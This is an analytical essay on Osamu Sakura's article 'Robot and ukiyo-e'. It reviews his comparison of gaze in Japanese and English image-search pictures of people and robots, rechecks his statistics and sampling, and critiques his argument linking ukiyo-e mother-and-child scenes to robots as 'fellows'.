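# Osamu Sakura's "Robot and ukiyo-e": what pictures say about how Japanese people relate to robots

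## What did Sakura set out to explain?

Osamu Sakura's *Robot and ukiyo-e*, published in *AI & Society* online in October 2021 and in print the following year, asks why Japan seems to accept robots so readily. Sakura ran Google image searches in Japanese and English and compared how the pictures position people and robots. The human and the robot mostly face each other in the English results, while in the Japanese results they more often look in the same direction, at something else or at the viewer. Sakura saw a similar arrangement in ukiyo-e, the woodblock prints and paintings of everyday life, actors, women and landscapes that Japanese artists made mainly in the Edo period (1603–1868). Mothers and children in these pictures often look at something else together. He argued from this similarity that Japanese society tends to see robots as companions who share a world with people.

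Sakura works in science and technology studies, which examines how science and society affect each other, and he came to it from primatology. He was at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute in 1987 and worked on two projects about West African primates, including chimpanzees, according to *佐倉 統 Sakura Osamu*, his entry in KAKEN, Japan's national database of research grants. He became a professor at the University of Tokyo in 2007. From 2017 he also led a team at the artificial intelligence centre of RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute, according to the University of Tokyo's profile *Professor SAKURA, Osamu*. He has since moved to Jissen Women's University, where KAKEN lists him for 2026 as a professor in the Faculty of Human and Social Studies.

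The article is eleven pages long, including references, and the journal published it under the heading "Open Forum". Sakura calls his picture analysis preliminary. He also admits that he has no professional training in the history of perspective and of how people view paintings in Japan, although much of his argument depends on that history. The article is best read as a proposal with some data.

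### Robots in factories

Sakura writes that nobody has convincingly explained why Japan is among the leading users of robots. He opens with figures on industrial robots, the programmable machines that weld, lift and assemble in factories. Japan had more of them in operation than any other country until 2015, when China overtook it. South Korea came third. Singapore, South Korea and Japan had the most robots per 10,000 employees, a measure called robot density. Sakura notes that Singapore's main ethnic group is Chinese, and he takes the two rankings together as a hint that something in East Asian culture and society affects how readily people there accept robots.

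The rankings have shifted since. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Japan installed 19% fewer than the year before and fell behind the United States to third place. It still has the second-largest stock, but China's is about 4.5 times as big, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The shares of world stock below come from IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), and the densities from the trade publication The Robot Report.

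| Country | Share of world stock, 2024 | New robots, 2025 | Robots per 10,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 43.5% | 354,000 | 166 |
| Japan | 9.7% | 36,219 | 446 |
| United States | 8.4% | almost 38,500 | eighth worldwide |
| South Korea | 8.4% | 30,000 | 1,220 |
| Germany | 6.0% | fewer than 25,000 | 449 |

It is harder now than it was in 2021 to explain these numbers by culture. The United States has caught up with South Korea in total number of robots, and Germany has as many robots per worker as Japan. On revised labour figures, China ranks only 22nd in the world for robots per worker, as Robotics 24/7's *IFR report* noted, even though Sakura traces Japanese and Chinese society to the same ancient roots.

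A more basic problem is that we can learn very little from factory robots about how people feel about robots. A manager buys a welding arm because wages are high or workers are scarce, and hardly anyone outside the plant ever sees it. The 38% rise in Brazil's installations in 2025, for example, doesn't need a cultural explanation. IFR traces it to the car industry, where installations more than tripled, probably because Chinese carmakers were investing in Brazil.

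Service robots, which work outside the factory and which the federation counts separately, may not be much better evidence. IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026) puts shipments of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025. Nearly half of those were for transport and logistics, so they too spend much of their time among goods and the staff who handle them.

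None of this undermines the article, because Sakura uses the figures only to raise his question. By the second page he has moved from how many robots Japan runs to how Japanese people picture them, which is the subject of his evidence.

### The case for culture, and the explanations already on offer

Sakura considers culture because of an idea from the sociology of technology, which Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman popularized as "the social shaping of technology". Developers design a machine for a purpose, but people find uses for it that the developers didn't foresee, unexpected situations follow, and the technology changes in response. If technologies develop this way, a society's history and habits help decide which robots spread and what they become, and a forecaster who watches only the laboratories will miss part of the process. Sakura applies the same point to the ethics of AI. He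 thinks discussing the "ethical, legal, and social issues" around a new technology is useful but insufficient, because it leaves out the cultural and historical background.

Sakura briefly reviews other scholars' cultural explanations for Japan's apparent ease with robots. Frédéric Kaplan argued in 2004 that Japanese culture does not set nature and technology against each other, and that people in Japan have "tamed" new machines by fitting them into this older relationship. In his account, Western culture opposes the natural to the artificial, and Western views of robots reflect that opposition. Sakura returns to Kaplan near the end of the article, when he describes humans and robots in Japan as "fellows" of similar rank. Toru Nishigaki, in books on AI from 1988 and 2018, pointed to the different religious backgrounds of East and West.

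The best-known of these ideas is techno-animism, the attitude of treating machines as having something like a soul or a life. Animism is the belief that things such as rocks, rivers and tools have a spirit or a life of their own. The anthropologist Anne Allison coined the term "techno-animism" in a 2006 book on Japanese toys and popular culture, arguing that animism in Japan extends to advanced technology. Many writers call techno-animism typical of Japan. Sakura finds the claim interesting but thinks it needs closer examination, and other scholars have criticised it more sharply.

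In 2018, Mateja Kovacic connected robots with Japan's manufacturing culture, or *monozukuri* (literally "making things"), and with the creation of a national history of robots. The historian Yulia Frumer examined how Japanese society has perceived robots over time.

When people wonder why Japan likes robots, they often think first of manga, or Japanese comics. Two of the works Sakura lists consider this explanation. Kenji Ito wrote about robots, atomic bombs and war in Japan around the Second World War, and Maika Nakao contributed a chapter called "Robots in Japanese Popular Culture" to Funk and Irrgang's *Robotics in Germany and Japan* (2014). According to Sakura, both analyse science fiction novels and manga as a root of the Japanese acceptance of robots. He mentions manga only in his sentence on Ito and Nakao. His own material consists of photographs and illustrations from the web, Japanese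 prints and a few stills from a 1953 film, so his results are not evidence for or against the idea that comics made the Japanese comfortable with robots.

These explanations concern how Japanese people relate to nature, religion, craft or stories. Sakura thinks they leave out how Japanese people relate to one another. He writes that few scholars had considered the link between actual human relationships in a society and its acceptance of robots, a gap he wants to fill. If people in Japan have a characteristic way of being together, perhaps they extend it to robots.

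Sakura acknowledges that part of this is an assumption. The article "assumes that the ready acceptance of robots in Japan" has to do with norms of relationships between people, and offers a framework and a method for checking this. He also assumes that this acceptance exists, but on the same page he cites surveys that have failed to find any special Japanese fondness for robots. He does not say how the two fit together. One could reconcile them by separating liking from familiarity, since a person can find a colleague tiresome and still treat them as a colleague. On that reading, the thing to explain is the kind of relationship people imagine having with a robot, whether or not they enjoy it.

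### Looking at the same thing

Sakura tries to understand how Japanese people relate to robots by studying pictures. Historians have long used pictures in a similar way. He cites Philippe Ariès, whose 1960 book on childhood and family life in earlier centuries used paintings as evidence of how people then saw one another. The premise is that whoever composes a picture unintentionally reveals their own view of the people in it through how they arrange it. Sakura applies this premise to both painters and companies that sell stock photographs, though it is easier to accept for painters.

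Sakura looks in the pictures for joint attention, a concept from developmental psychology. Joint attention means that two people attend to the same object and each is aware that the other is attending to it. Suppose a dog barks, and a baby and its mother both turn to look. Their attention becomes joint only when the baby glances back to see whether its mother has noticed the dog too. In the first few months of life, babies cannot follow their mother's gaze to an object, and joint attention usually appears at about nine months.

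Sakura calls the object in such a scene, here the dog, the third item (sometimes "third term"). It can be a thing, a person or just a direction, as long as it lies outside the pair and both of them look towards it. In one of the article's prints, made by Shōun Yamamoto in 1907, well after the Edo period had ended, a mother and infant gaze at something together. The print's title includes the words *Goran nasai*, "Look at this".

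Joint attention interests Sakura because looking where someone else is looking, and understanding that the thing matters to them, requires mental abilities somewhat like theirs. A picture in which a robot and a person look at the same thing may therefore imply that the robot has such abilities, while a picture of a person inspecting a robot need not. The psychiatrist Osamu Kitayama had already extended the idea of joint attention from infants to Japanese relationships in general, and Sakura extends it to machines. Still images show only which way the eyes point, so the viewer has to supply the mutual awareness that distinguishes joint attention from looking in parallel.

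### Where the article came from

Sakura proposed an answer before he had his counts. The abstract of his 2019 talk to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, *A preliminary discussion on cultural variabilities in human-AI relation*, already contains the main comparison. It says that Japanese pictures tend to place humans and robots side by side, while Western photographs tend to show them "gazing together", which must be a slip for gazing at each other. It also suggests that Japanese society may regard AI and robots as more human-like than Western countries do.

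It also lists what was missing: a more organised analysis of pictures on the internet, a careful study of animism, and systematic surveys comparing East Asian countries. The 2021 article makes a first attempt at the picture analysis and again lists animism and the East Asian comparison as future work. Its searches tested a pattern that Sakura believed he had already seen, which matters when reading the results.

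His research programme tended toward the same view. RIKEN AIP's *Osamu Sakura*, the page for his RIKEN team (now marked as closed), describes research on the public image of AI and robots in Japan and other East Asian countries. The team expected this image to differ somewhat from the Western one, on the grounds that Christian thinking stresses the gap between humans and animals, while Buddhism places humans within nature.

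The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science supported the paper with two grants, one of them for a project on how people in different disciplines have talked about "Japaneseness". The Japan Science and Technology Agency supported it through PATH-AI, a project on privacy, agency and trust between humans and AI across cultures. Sakura also lists a cooperative research programme with the electronics company NEC, and declares no conflict of interest.

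The Society's other grant, 15.73 million yen over four years from April 2019, funded a study of techno-animism itself, which Sakura led with colleagues at Hitotsubashi and Chiba universities. According to KAKEN's *Theoretical and comparative studies of the concept of "techno-animism"*, the team objected that debate about the ethics of AI and robots relies mainly on Western frameworks, and proposed to test the strengths and faults of techno-animism as an alternative. In their closing summary, they called the concept effective for fostering a society in which people and robots live together. They had found elements of it in some Japanese robotics research, but wrote that further study was needed to determine whether it is peculiar to Japan.

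## What did the image searches find, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Sakura ran his Google searches on 8 February and 12 June 2021, using two sets of keywords in English and Japanese. Set 1 was "robot, human, relationships" (ロボット, 人, 関係), and Set 2 was "robots, people, interpersonal" (ロボット, 人々, 対人関係). He took the pictures in the order Google listed them, skipped any that showed neither a person nor a robot, and stopped at 100 for each search. He sorted the pictures that showed a person and a robot together by where they were looking.

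Sakura ran the second search between 9 April, when the journal received the article, and 21 June, when it accepted it. He doesn't explain why he searched again. If he used one set of keywords on each date, as his wording suggests, Set 2 was a check on a result he had already submitted, perhaps at a reviewer's request. The check was useful because the result could have failed to repeat.

### The counts

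Set 1 produced these pictures:

| What the picture shows | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Person and robot facing each other | 39 | 12 |
| Person and robot looking the same way | 12 | 21 |
| Several figures, several gaze patterns | 3 | 3 |
| Person and robot, gaze unclear | 24 | 8 |
| Robot only | 15 | 50 |
| Person only | 7 | 6 |

Of the pictures Sakura sorted as either facing or same-direction, 24% of the English ones (12 of 51) and 64% of the Japanese ones (21 of 33) were same-direction. In Set 2, the shares were 23% (7 of 31) and 59% (16 of 27). Set 2 used different keywords but showed almost the same gap, which is the best reason to think the difference in gaze is real.

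Sakura's summary overstates his counts. He writes that in the Japanese search the person and the robot faced the same direction "in most of the images". They did so in 21 pictures, which is most of the 33 he could sort one way or the other. But it is slightly less than half of the 44 Japanese pictures in Set 1 that showed both a person and a robot, and about a fifth of the whole sample. The English result is also weaker when counted this way, since the 39 facing pictures are exactly half of the 78 that showed both figures. By far the most common Japanese picture was a robot alone.

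### Checking the tests

Sakura used the chi-squared test, which measures how far a table of counts departs from what we would expect if language made no difference. The expected count for each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of pictures in the table, as the statistics primer *Operating with Data* explains. We then square the difference between each cell's actual and expected counts, divide by the expected count, and add up the results.

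For the whole of Set 1, both samples have 100 pictures, so the expected number in each language is half the combined count. There were 51 facing pictures, so we would expect 25.5 in each language. The English search had 13.5 more than that and the Japanese search 13.5 fewer, which together add 14.3 to the chi-squared total. The same-direction pictures add 2.5, the multiple and unclear ones (which Sakura merged) 6.7, the robot-only pictures 18.8 and the person-only pictures 0.1. The total is 42.4, which matches the printed figure. Nearly half of it comes from pictures of robots alone, which have no bearing on how people and robots look at each other.

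The printed results for the tests of gaze alone do not match the counts. In Set 1, this test covers 84 pictures, 51 English and 33 Japanese. By coincidence, 51 of the 84 are facing and 33 are same-direction. The expected number of English facing pictures is 51 × 51 ÷ 84, or about 31, and the actual number is 39. All four cells differ from their expected values by about 8, and they add 2.1, 3.2, 3.2 and 5.0 to the chi-squared statistic, for a total of 13.5. Sakura printed 16.7.

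The facing and same-direction rows contributed 14.29 and 2.45 to the overall test, a total of 16.7. Sakura seems to have reused those two rows, with expected numbers based on all 200 pictures, when he should have calculated new expected numbers for the 84. The probability of getting a difference this large by chance is about 0.0002, not below 0.0001 as he reports.

For Set 2, Sakura printed 16.8, but the correct value is 8.1. The same mistake would have produced 8.35, so it can't fully explain the 16.8. That figure is probably a misprint, because he reported a probability below 0.005, which fits a value near 8. A value of 16.8 would have justified the stricter "below 0.0001" that he gave for Set 1. The article carries no correction. Both differences in gaze remain statistically significant, so neither error changes the conclusion.

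Across all the categories, Set 2 showed no significant difference between the languages. The test statistic was 9.15 with four degrees of freedom (the number of categories minus one), giving a probability of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The statistic was far below the 42.4 of Set 1, and most of the drop comes from the robot-only pictures discussed below.

### Deciding who is looking where

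Even with correct arithmetic, the counts can be trusted only if the pictures are in the right categories. Sakura had predicted the result in 2019, and he reports no second coder. He writes that there was "no ambiguity in classification", yet he put 32 pictures from Set 1 in a category for gazes that were hard to judge. Perhaps he means that it was always obvious when a gaze was unclear, but checking this would require a second person to sort the same pictures.

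Coders disagree even about simpler things than gaze. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021), in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, had two people classify image-search results for "artificial intelligence". On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the coders scored 0.73 on whether a picture contained anything human-like, 0.69 on race and 0.67 on sex. They then settled their disagreements by discussion. A robot's gaze may be even harder to classify, because some robots have no eyes.

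The unclear pictures probably don't explain the result. If half of them in each language were facing and half same-direction, the chi-squared value for Set 1 would be about 9, which is still significant. The gap would disappear only if every unclear English picture were same-direction and every unclear Japanese picture were facing, which would make the shares 48% and 51%. Sakura writes that he classed pictures with multiple gaze patterns as same-direction, but he reports them separately. Moving them into that category makes almost no difference.

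A more serious problem is that Sakura counted a person and a robot as looking in the same direction when both faced the camera. He interprets same-direction pictures as showing the pair sharing attention to something outside themselves, but people look at the camera because a photographer is there. An engineer and a new robot posed for the press, for example, would both face forward. Sakura doesn't report how many of the 21 Japanese pictures were like this. If Google's Japanese results contained more press photographs and its English results more staged stock images, that could produce these counts without any difference in how people think of robots.

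### One search on one day

Google can return different pictures for the same search. Makhortykh and colleagues had 33 automated browsers with cleared histories run the same Google image search at the same time from the same region. Across the browsers, 16 different pictures appeared in places 11 to 20. Search engines shuffle results partly to test which order works best, so a single search shows only some of the pictures Google might return. Sakura doesn't say where he searched from, whether he was logged in, or whether he repeated any search.

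Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, designed their study of image search around this problem. They used 240 automated browsers in London, Ohio and California to collect results on two days in March 2021, between Sakura's two dates. They repeated each query ten times and removed duplicates. They searched only in English to avoid confusing the effects of language and region.

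Sakura doesn't mention removing duplicates either. Photographers often sell several pictures of the same model with the same robot, but the chi-squared test treats each picture as an independent observation. Ten shots from one session are closer to one observation than to ten, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the test indicates.

### Does English stand for the West?

Sakura compares Japanese search results with English ones, but he draws conclusions about Japan and "Europe and the United States". Magno, Araújo and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes in Search Engine Results*, give reason to doubt that search results in a language can support conclusions about a region. They searched for "woman", "beautiful woman" and "ugly woman" in the official languages of 42 countries, including Japan, and compared the top 100 pictures. Countries that shared a language had many pictures in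 common, while countries with different languages had almost none, because search engines index a picture by the text of the page it appears on.

Sakura's Japanese results are a reasonable sample of pictures on Japanese pages, most of which are made for readers in Japan. His English results come from English pages anywhere, including India, Singapore and the international websites of Japanese companies, and include almost nothing from French, German or Italian pages. His searches found a difference between two languages, but it is an open question whether that difference extends to Western societies in general.

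The results also depend on the search engine. When Magno and colleagues compared Google with Bing for the same query and country, on average only 4% to 11% of the pictures found by either engine appeared in both.

Sakura gives two reasons to think that Google's algorithm did not create his result. He sees no plausible way for it to connect a picture's composition with the language of a search. He also thinks that any bias in the algorithm most likely comes from its training data, which reflects tendencies in real society.

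The first reason is weak, because Google can affect how often gaze appears in the results without recognising it. If the English keywords lead to magazine articles about falling in love with robots and the Japanese keywords lead to company announcements, the pictures will be composed differently because they come from different kinds of pages. The English word "relationships" also suggests couples, who often look at each other in photographs. But Set 2 didn't use that word and the gap was about the same size, which counts against this particular explanation.

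The second reason has better support, because two studies show that search results can reflect the culture of the people who use a language. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the main local language of 37 countries. Men made up a larger share of the results in more unequal countries, and the pattern held three months later in 52 countries. *A "Perspectival" Mirror of the Elephant* (2023) compares ordinary Google searches about Buddhism. The English results were mainly meditation centres and educational channels, while the Vietnamese results were Buddhist organisations' pages about ceremonies.

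Image searches don't reflect a society accurately. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's figures, gender inequality accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in search results between countries. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) found in *Online images amplify gender bias* that the growth of images online makes gender bias worse, so pictures can exaggerate a tendency as well as record it. Vlasceanu and Amodio could also compare dozens of countries against a separate measure of inequality, whereas Sakura has only two languages and no independent measure of how their speakers regard robots.

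### The fifty robots on their own

The largest difference in Set 1 was in robot-only pictures, with 50 in Japanese and 15 in English, even though the keywords included a word for people. Sakura again thinks the algorithm is unlikely to have caused such a large gap. He takes the gap as a sign that people in Japan see robots as "somewhat independent entities" that they can discuss without reference to humans.

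The Japanese keyword suggests a simpler explanation, which Sakura doesn't consider. 関係 means "relationship", but after a noun it can also mean "related to", so ロボット関係 covers anything to do with robots, such as jobs, companies and trade fairs. Pages like that are full of pictures of robots. Sakura had run into a similar problem when he tried the method on humans and monkeys. The word "relation" brought up diagrams of how species are related by descent, and he decided he needed a different method.

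Set 2 can be used to test this explanation, because 対人関係 means relations between people and cannot mean "robot-related". If the ambiguous keyword caused the gap, the gap should be smaller in Set 2, and it seems to be. With 100 pictures in each language, the facing and same-direction pictures account for 8.35 of the overall chi-squared value of 9.15, which leaves 0.8 for all the other categories together. With so small a remainder, the Japanese search can have returned at most seven more robot-only pictures than the English one, compared with 35 more in Set 1. If the gap came from a Japanese habit of seeing robots as independent, it should not depend so heavily on one search word.

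Sakura's reading is also hard to disprove. In Set 1, 78 of the English pictures showed a person and a robot together, compared with 44 of the Japanese ones. If the numbers had been reversed, he could have cited them as evidence that Japanese people see robots as companions.

Two of the 50 pictures showed a robot with a pet. Sakura found no such picture in the English results and suggests that robots are closer to companion animals in the Japanese imagination. But if English robot-only pictures included pets at the same 4% rate, a sample of 15 would contain none more than half the time.

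### What a sound repeat would need

Vlasceanu and Amodio's study would be a good model for a repeat of Sakura's. They translated their keyword into each language and then back again to check it, which might have exposed the problem with 関係. They cleared the browser history between searches and used a virtual private network so that each search appeared to come from the country being studied. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis coded the first 100 pictures, and a different one did the same three months later. The results for countries in both rounds still correlated at only 0.60, so a repeat of Sakura's study should collect pictures on many days. Vlasceanu and Amodio also published their data. Sakura states that all his data are in the text of his article, but it contains counts and not the pictures, so nobody can sort the pictures again.

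A repeat would also need at least two coders for gaze and a separate category for looking at the camera. It should treat pictures from the same photo session as a group. Conclusions about the West would require searches in several European languages. Each search could also be limited to websites from one country. When Magno and colleagues limited their searches by country, the overlap between countries that share a language almost disappeared.

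It should also include pictures without robots. If Japanese photographs of two people show them side by side more often than English ones do, that would fit Sakura's idea that people in Japan extend their way of being together to machines. But if Japanese photographs also more often show people standing next to their new cars and facing the camera, the pose would be a habit of photography and would tell us little about robots.

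## How does the argument get from woodblock prints to robots?

The image searches suggest that people and robots look the same way more often in Japanese pictures than in English ones, but they can't tell us what the pose means. Sakura interprets it with ideas from psychiatry, film, social history and art history. His argument has four steps:

1. Japanese prints often show a mother and child looking at something together, and Western paintings rarely do.
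2. Adults in Japan relate to one another in the same way.
3. Japanese pictures also draw the viewer into the scene, so that the viewer joins the pair.
4. A robot that looks the same way as a person in a Japanese picture is therefore a fellow member of a shared world.

### 1. Mothers and children look at things together

The psychiatrist Osamu Kitayama uses the term "viewing together" for pictures in which two or more people look at the same object. Sakura takes his figures from Kitayama's 2005 chapter. Of 213 ukiyo-e of a mother and child, about 20% showed the two viewing something together, or about half on a looser definition. The share in Western paintings was about 5%.

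In *Psychoanalytical Observations of Japanese Ukiyo-e*, the text of a lecture, Kitayama (2021) describes making a count of this kind. He looked at nearly 15,000 ukiyo-e and found about 500 with children in them, of which about 370 showed a mother and child. He sorted 350 of these into eight categories, and more than 30% were "viewing together". He gave the lecture in Berlin in April 2014 (JDZB, *Psychoanalytical Observations of Japanese Ukiyoe*, 2014, a notice from the Japanese-German centre that hosted it), so he may have added prints after 2005. He doesn't say how he chose the 15,000 or whether anyone else checked his sorting.

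In the lecture, Kitayama reaches "approximately half" by adding two more categories. In "parallel" prints, the mother and child do different things side by side. In one, the child plays with rice powder while the mother makes dumplings from it. In "support" prints, the woman holds an infant who is playing with something, such as a cat. The two people in these scenes keep each other company but needn't be attending to the same thing, so the scenes don't meet the strict definition of joint attention. By that definition, most of the prints in both counts don't show joint attention.

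Strict examples from the Edo period exist, and they suit the argument better than the 1907 print that Sakura reproduces. *Woman and Small Boy*, a catalogue entry from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, describes a print by Katsukawa Shunchō, who was active from about 1783 to 1795. In it, a boy points to a cicada on a branch and his mother takes an interest. Other prints differ, such as one by Kitagawa Utamaro from about 1793, in which the gazes circle among the figures. The Met's *Mother and Child* describes a mother sticking out her tongue at her child, the child reaching towards her reflection, and another woman laughing.

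The Western figure of 5% is much less reliable than the Japanese one. Kitayama's Western pictures are mainly of the Virgin Mary and the infant Jesus, and he doesn't say how many there are. His 5% could be 2 pictures out of 40 or 20 out of 400. Sakura calls the Japanese share "significantly more", but nobody can test that without knowing the size of the Western sample. Kitayama warns that he can't make a precise comparison, because Western art has no genre like ukiyo-e.

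The difference in genre could explain much of the gap. A painter of the Virgin and Child makes an image for worship and has little reason to include a cicada. Suwaki (2016), in *浮世絵にみる母と子の図像*, a conference abstract on mothers and children in ukiyo-e, notes that Japanese artists first treated their everyday life as a serious subject in the mid-eighteenth century, and that this was unusual among the cultures of the time. A fairer comparison would use Western pictures of ordinary homes. Kyoto University's *Images of Familial Intimacy in Eastern and Western Art*, a collection edited by Toshiharu Nakamura, covers seventeenth-century Dutch domestic scenes as well as ukiyo-e.

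The two sets of counts are also mismatched. Sakura's argument requires Western mothers and children to face each other, as the people and robots do in his English results. Kitayama had a "face to face" category, but he gives no figure for it in the lecture, in Japan or the West. He says that many of the holy pairs seem to share something "eternal or absolute" instead of a visible object. Sakura also counts a pair looking at the viewer as looking the same way, while Kitayama requires an object that both view. Under Sakura's rule, a Virgin and Child who both look out at the worshipper would be grouped with the Japanese robot pictures.

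Kitayama acknowledges that men made, sold and bought the prints, mostly as pictures of beautiful women. The mothers are always young and pretty, nearly all the children are boys, and there are no fathers. Yūko Tanaka, a scholar of Edo culture whom Sakura cites, argues that the mother and child stand in for a woman and a man, and she connects this with the prints' pornographic function. The prints may therefore be better evidence of what men in Edo liked to imagine than of how mothers treated their children.

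One part of the theory has experimental support. In *発達臨床ならびに感性心理学的視点から見る日本の育児文化*, a grant report on Japanese child-rearing, Kitayama, Endo and colleagues (2002) altered a print by Suzuki Harunobu of a mother and child in a garden. They varied how close the figures were, which way they faced and whether there was a bird to look at. Students rated the woman on ten pairs of adjectives. The students found her warm and motherly both when she looked at the child and when she and the child looked at the bird. In the pictures where both looked at the bird, they also thought the two were talking. Miura (2004), in *Interpretation and Impression of Ambiguous Eye Gaze of a Mother and Child*, also found that joint attention made a good impression even when the figures didn't face each other.

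So viewers do supply the mutual awareness that a still picture can't show. But the students also thought well of a mother who looked straight at her child, which gives no reason to think facing someone is colder or more distant. And we can't tell from the experiment whether people outside Japan would read the prints differently.

Sakura cites chapters by Tanaka, Miura, Yamada and Yamaguchi alongside Kitayama's. All of them come from the book Kitayama edited, and Tanaka and Miura had worked with him on the grant. These chapters add detail to his theory but don't independently confirm it.

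### 2. Adults do the same

Kitayama saw the same posture in prints of adults, and Sakura, like him, treats it as a general pattern of Japanese relationships. The things people look at in these pictures are often fleeting, such as falling petals or a hazy moon. Sakura suggests, without testing the idea, that this may explain why relationships in Japan are sensitive and subtle at their best, but at their worst require people to keep "reading the atmosphere" to work out what others feel.

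For Kitayama, the object often matters less than the people looking at it. His favourite print shows a mother and child staring at a hole in an umbrella. He calls the hole "seemingly meaningless" and is more interested in the pair's emotional and physical closeness. He thinks people tend to share feelings such as warmth, fear and sadness when they are side by side, often touching. Sakura mainly borrows another part of the theory, the mental ability that joint attention requires. A robot with that ability is easier to imagine than one that shares someone's sadness about the moon, so the part of the theory Kitayama cares about most may not carry over to machines.

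Sakura's evidence about adults comes from the films of Yasujirō Ozu. In *Tokyo Story* (1953), an elderly couple whose grown-up children have little time for them sit side by side and look at the sea. The critic Shigehiko Hasumi, a leading champion of Ozu, objects to calling Ozu's films "Japanese" because their techniques are not confined to one local culture. Sakura replies that Hasumi is talking about the grammar of film-making, while he himself is interested in the relationships Ozu depicts, which he considers truly realistic.

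This reply doesn't work well because Sakura's evidence is how Ozu arranges his actors, and where they sit and which way they look are part of the grammar Hasumi had in mind. If Ozu put people side by side because he liked how it looked on screen, the pose is evidence about Ozu rather than Japan. To show otherwise, Sakura would need examples from other Japanese directors or observations of real couples.

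Sakura next turns to *seken*, the web of other people whose opinion constrains a person in Japan. According to Kinya Abe, a Japanese historian of the West, individuals make up Western society, whereas in Japan the seken defines the individual. Sakura connects this with viewing together because both involve something beyond the pair. People in a seken deal with each other while keeping third parties in mind.

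The connection is loose, since a moon that two people admire together doesn't judge them the way neighbours do. Sakura also admits he can't tell which way the influence runs. Viewing together in infancy might produce adults who live by seken, a society built on seken might teach mothers and infants to look at things together, or each might reinforce the other.

Joint attention is a normal milestone of infancy, so the ability can't be peculiar to Japan. At most, Japanese parents and children might do it more often, or Japanese artists might value it more. Sakura describes Kitayama's pattern as "unique to Japanese interpersonal relationships", but in his lecture Kitayama claims only "a relative difference between West and East" and gives Western exceptions. The German painter Caspar David Friedrich showed people shoulder to shoulder, sharing a sense of loss. In fifteenth-century Florentine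 reliefs, Mary and Jesus seem to share one world. Kitayama says this is because the sculptor had to make both figures from a single piece of material. If the material can produce the effect in Florence, the format and market for prints could have helped to produce it in Edo. Researchers would have to observe families in several countries to settle the matter.

### 3. The viewer joins in

Sakura then turns to how viewers relate to pictures. Tanaka argues that Japanese artists adopted European perspective in the eighteenth century to connect the viewer's world with that of the picture, not to make pictures more realistic. In her account, Western viewers look at a painting as a separate object, while Japanese viewers enter the scene and identify with the characters.

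Tanaka builds on the art historian Fumikazu Kishi's study of uki-e, the type of ukiyo-e that uses Western linear perspective. In linear perspective, lines that are parallel in reality meet at a vanishing point, so distant things look smaller. The older Japanese method, parallel drawing, keeps such lines parallel, as though we were looking down from a height. Masanobu Okumura (1686–1764) used both in the same pictures of kabuki theatres. Kishi thinks he mixed them on purpose, using parallel drawing for the actors' expressions and other details on the stage, and linear perspective for the excitement of a large audience. People commonly assume instead that Okumura hadn't mastered the new technique.

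Kishi's reading is attractive because it explains why each method appears where it does, but it doesn't rule out inexperience. Inaga's *西洋舶来の書籍情報と徳川日本の視覚文化の変貌*, a study of imported Western books and Japanese visual culture, describes how Western knowledge in this period came through the Dutch trading post at Nagasaki. An artist with few models to learn from might use the new method for the hall, where it was easiest, and keep the old one for the faces.

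The art historian Shūji Takashina argues that a Western painter looks from one fixed point and uses a frame to cut a scene out of the world, while a Japanese painter moves between viewpoints, enlarges some things, sometimes goes back and forth in time, and combines everything on one surface. The picture ends at the edge of the folding screen or sliding door, but the scene seems to continue past it. Takashina also points to scrolls, which viewers follow as a continuous story, and to branches that hang into a picture from above. He says Western painters didn't use hanging branches this way until Claude Monet, an admirer of ukiyo-e, painted his water lilies.

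Sakura illustrates the effect well with a view of the Haneda ferry by Hiroshige Utagawa (1797–1858). A boat is heading for a shrine across the river, but we see only the boatman's hands and part of his feet. The rest of him must be outside the picture, roughly where we are, so we seem to be sitting in the boat. But printmakers also cut figures off for practical reasons. Shunchō's print with the cicada is about 64 centimetres tall and only 11 wide, and the Met attributes the mother's missing left arm to a convention of cropping images to fit the sheet.

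At least one Japanese picture does depend on the viewer's body. Yamada (2005), in *絵画における一対多の視線の動きの表現*, studied gazes in a painting on Edo-period sliding doors. A painted figure can normally look in only one direction, but in this painting a person's gaze appears to move from one companion to another as the viewer moves.

Western pictures can also include the viewer. In *Las Meninas* (1656), Diego Velázquez painted himself looking out from behind his canvas, while a mirror on the far wall shows the king and queen, who seem to stand about where we are. The two traditions have also borrowed from each other. Uki-e began with European perspective, and according to the Met's entry for *Mother and Child*, a print from about 1800, Utamaro's pictures of mothers and children influenced the American painter Mary Cassatt.

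Sakura then applies the idea to photographs. When a person and a robot are side by side, he writes, they are viewing the third item together and also inviting the viewer into their world. Yet most of what Kishi and Takashina describe is lost in a photograph. In any country, a camera normally records a scene from one fixed point, in linear perspective. If the person and robot are looking at us, we are what they are looking at, whereas Hiroshige's print puts us in the boat, looking at the shrine with everyone else.

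### 4. The robot becomes a fellow

Sakura argues that someone who composes a picture of a person and a robot looking in the same direction unconsciously assumes that the robot can share attention, and so belongs to the same seken. He concludes that humans and robots in Japan do not differ greatly in rank and are "fellows" who belong to the same "world".

But Sakura's model for this relationship is a mother and child, who are very unequal. Kitayama links viewing together to *amae*, the need to depend on another person's love. Basak (2018), in *Japanese Quality of Amae & Transience*, describes amae as a child's dependent love for an adult, especially its mother. If a robot took the child's place in the picture, people would look after it, and if it took the mother's place, they would depend on it, so in neither case would people and robots be fellows of similar rank.

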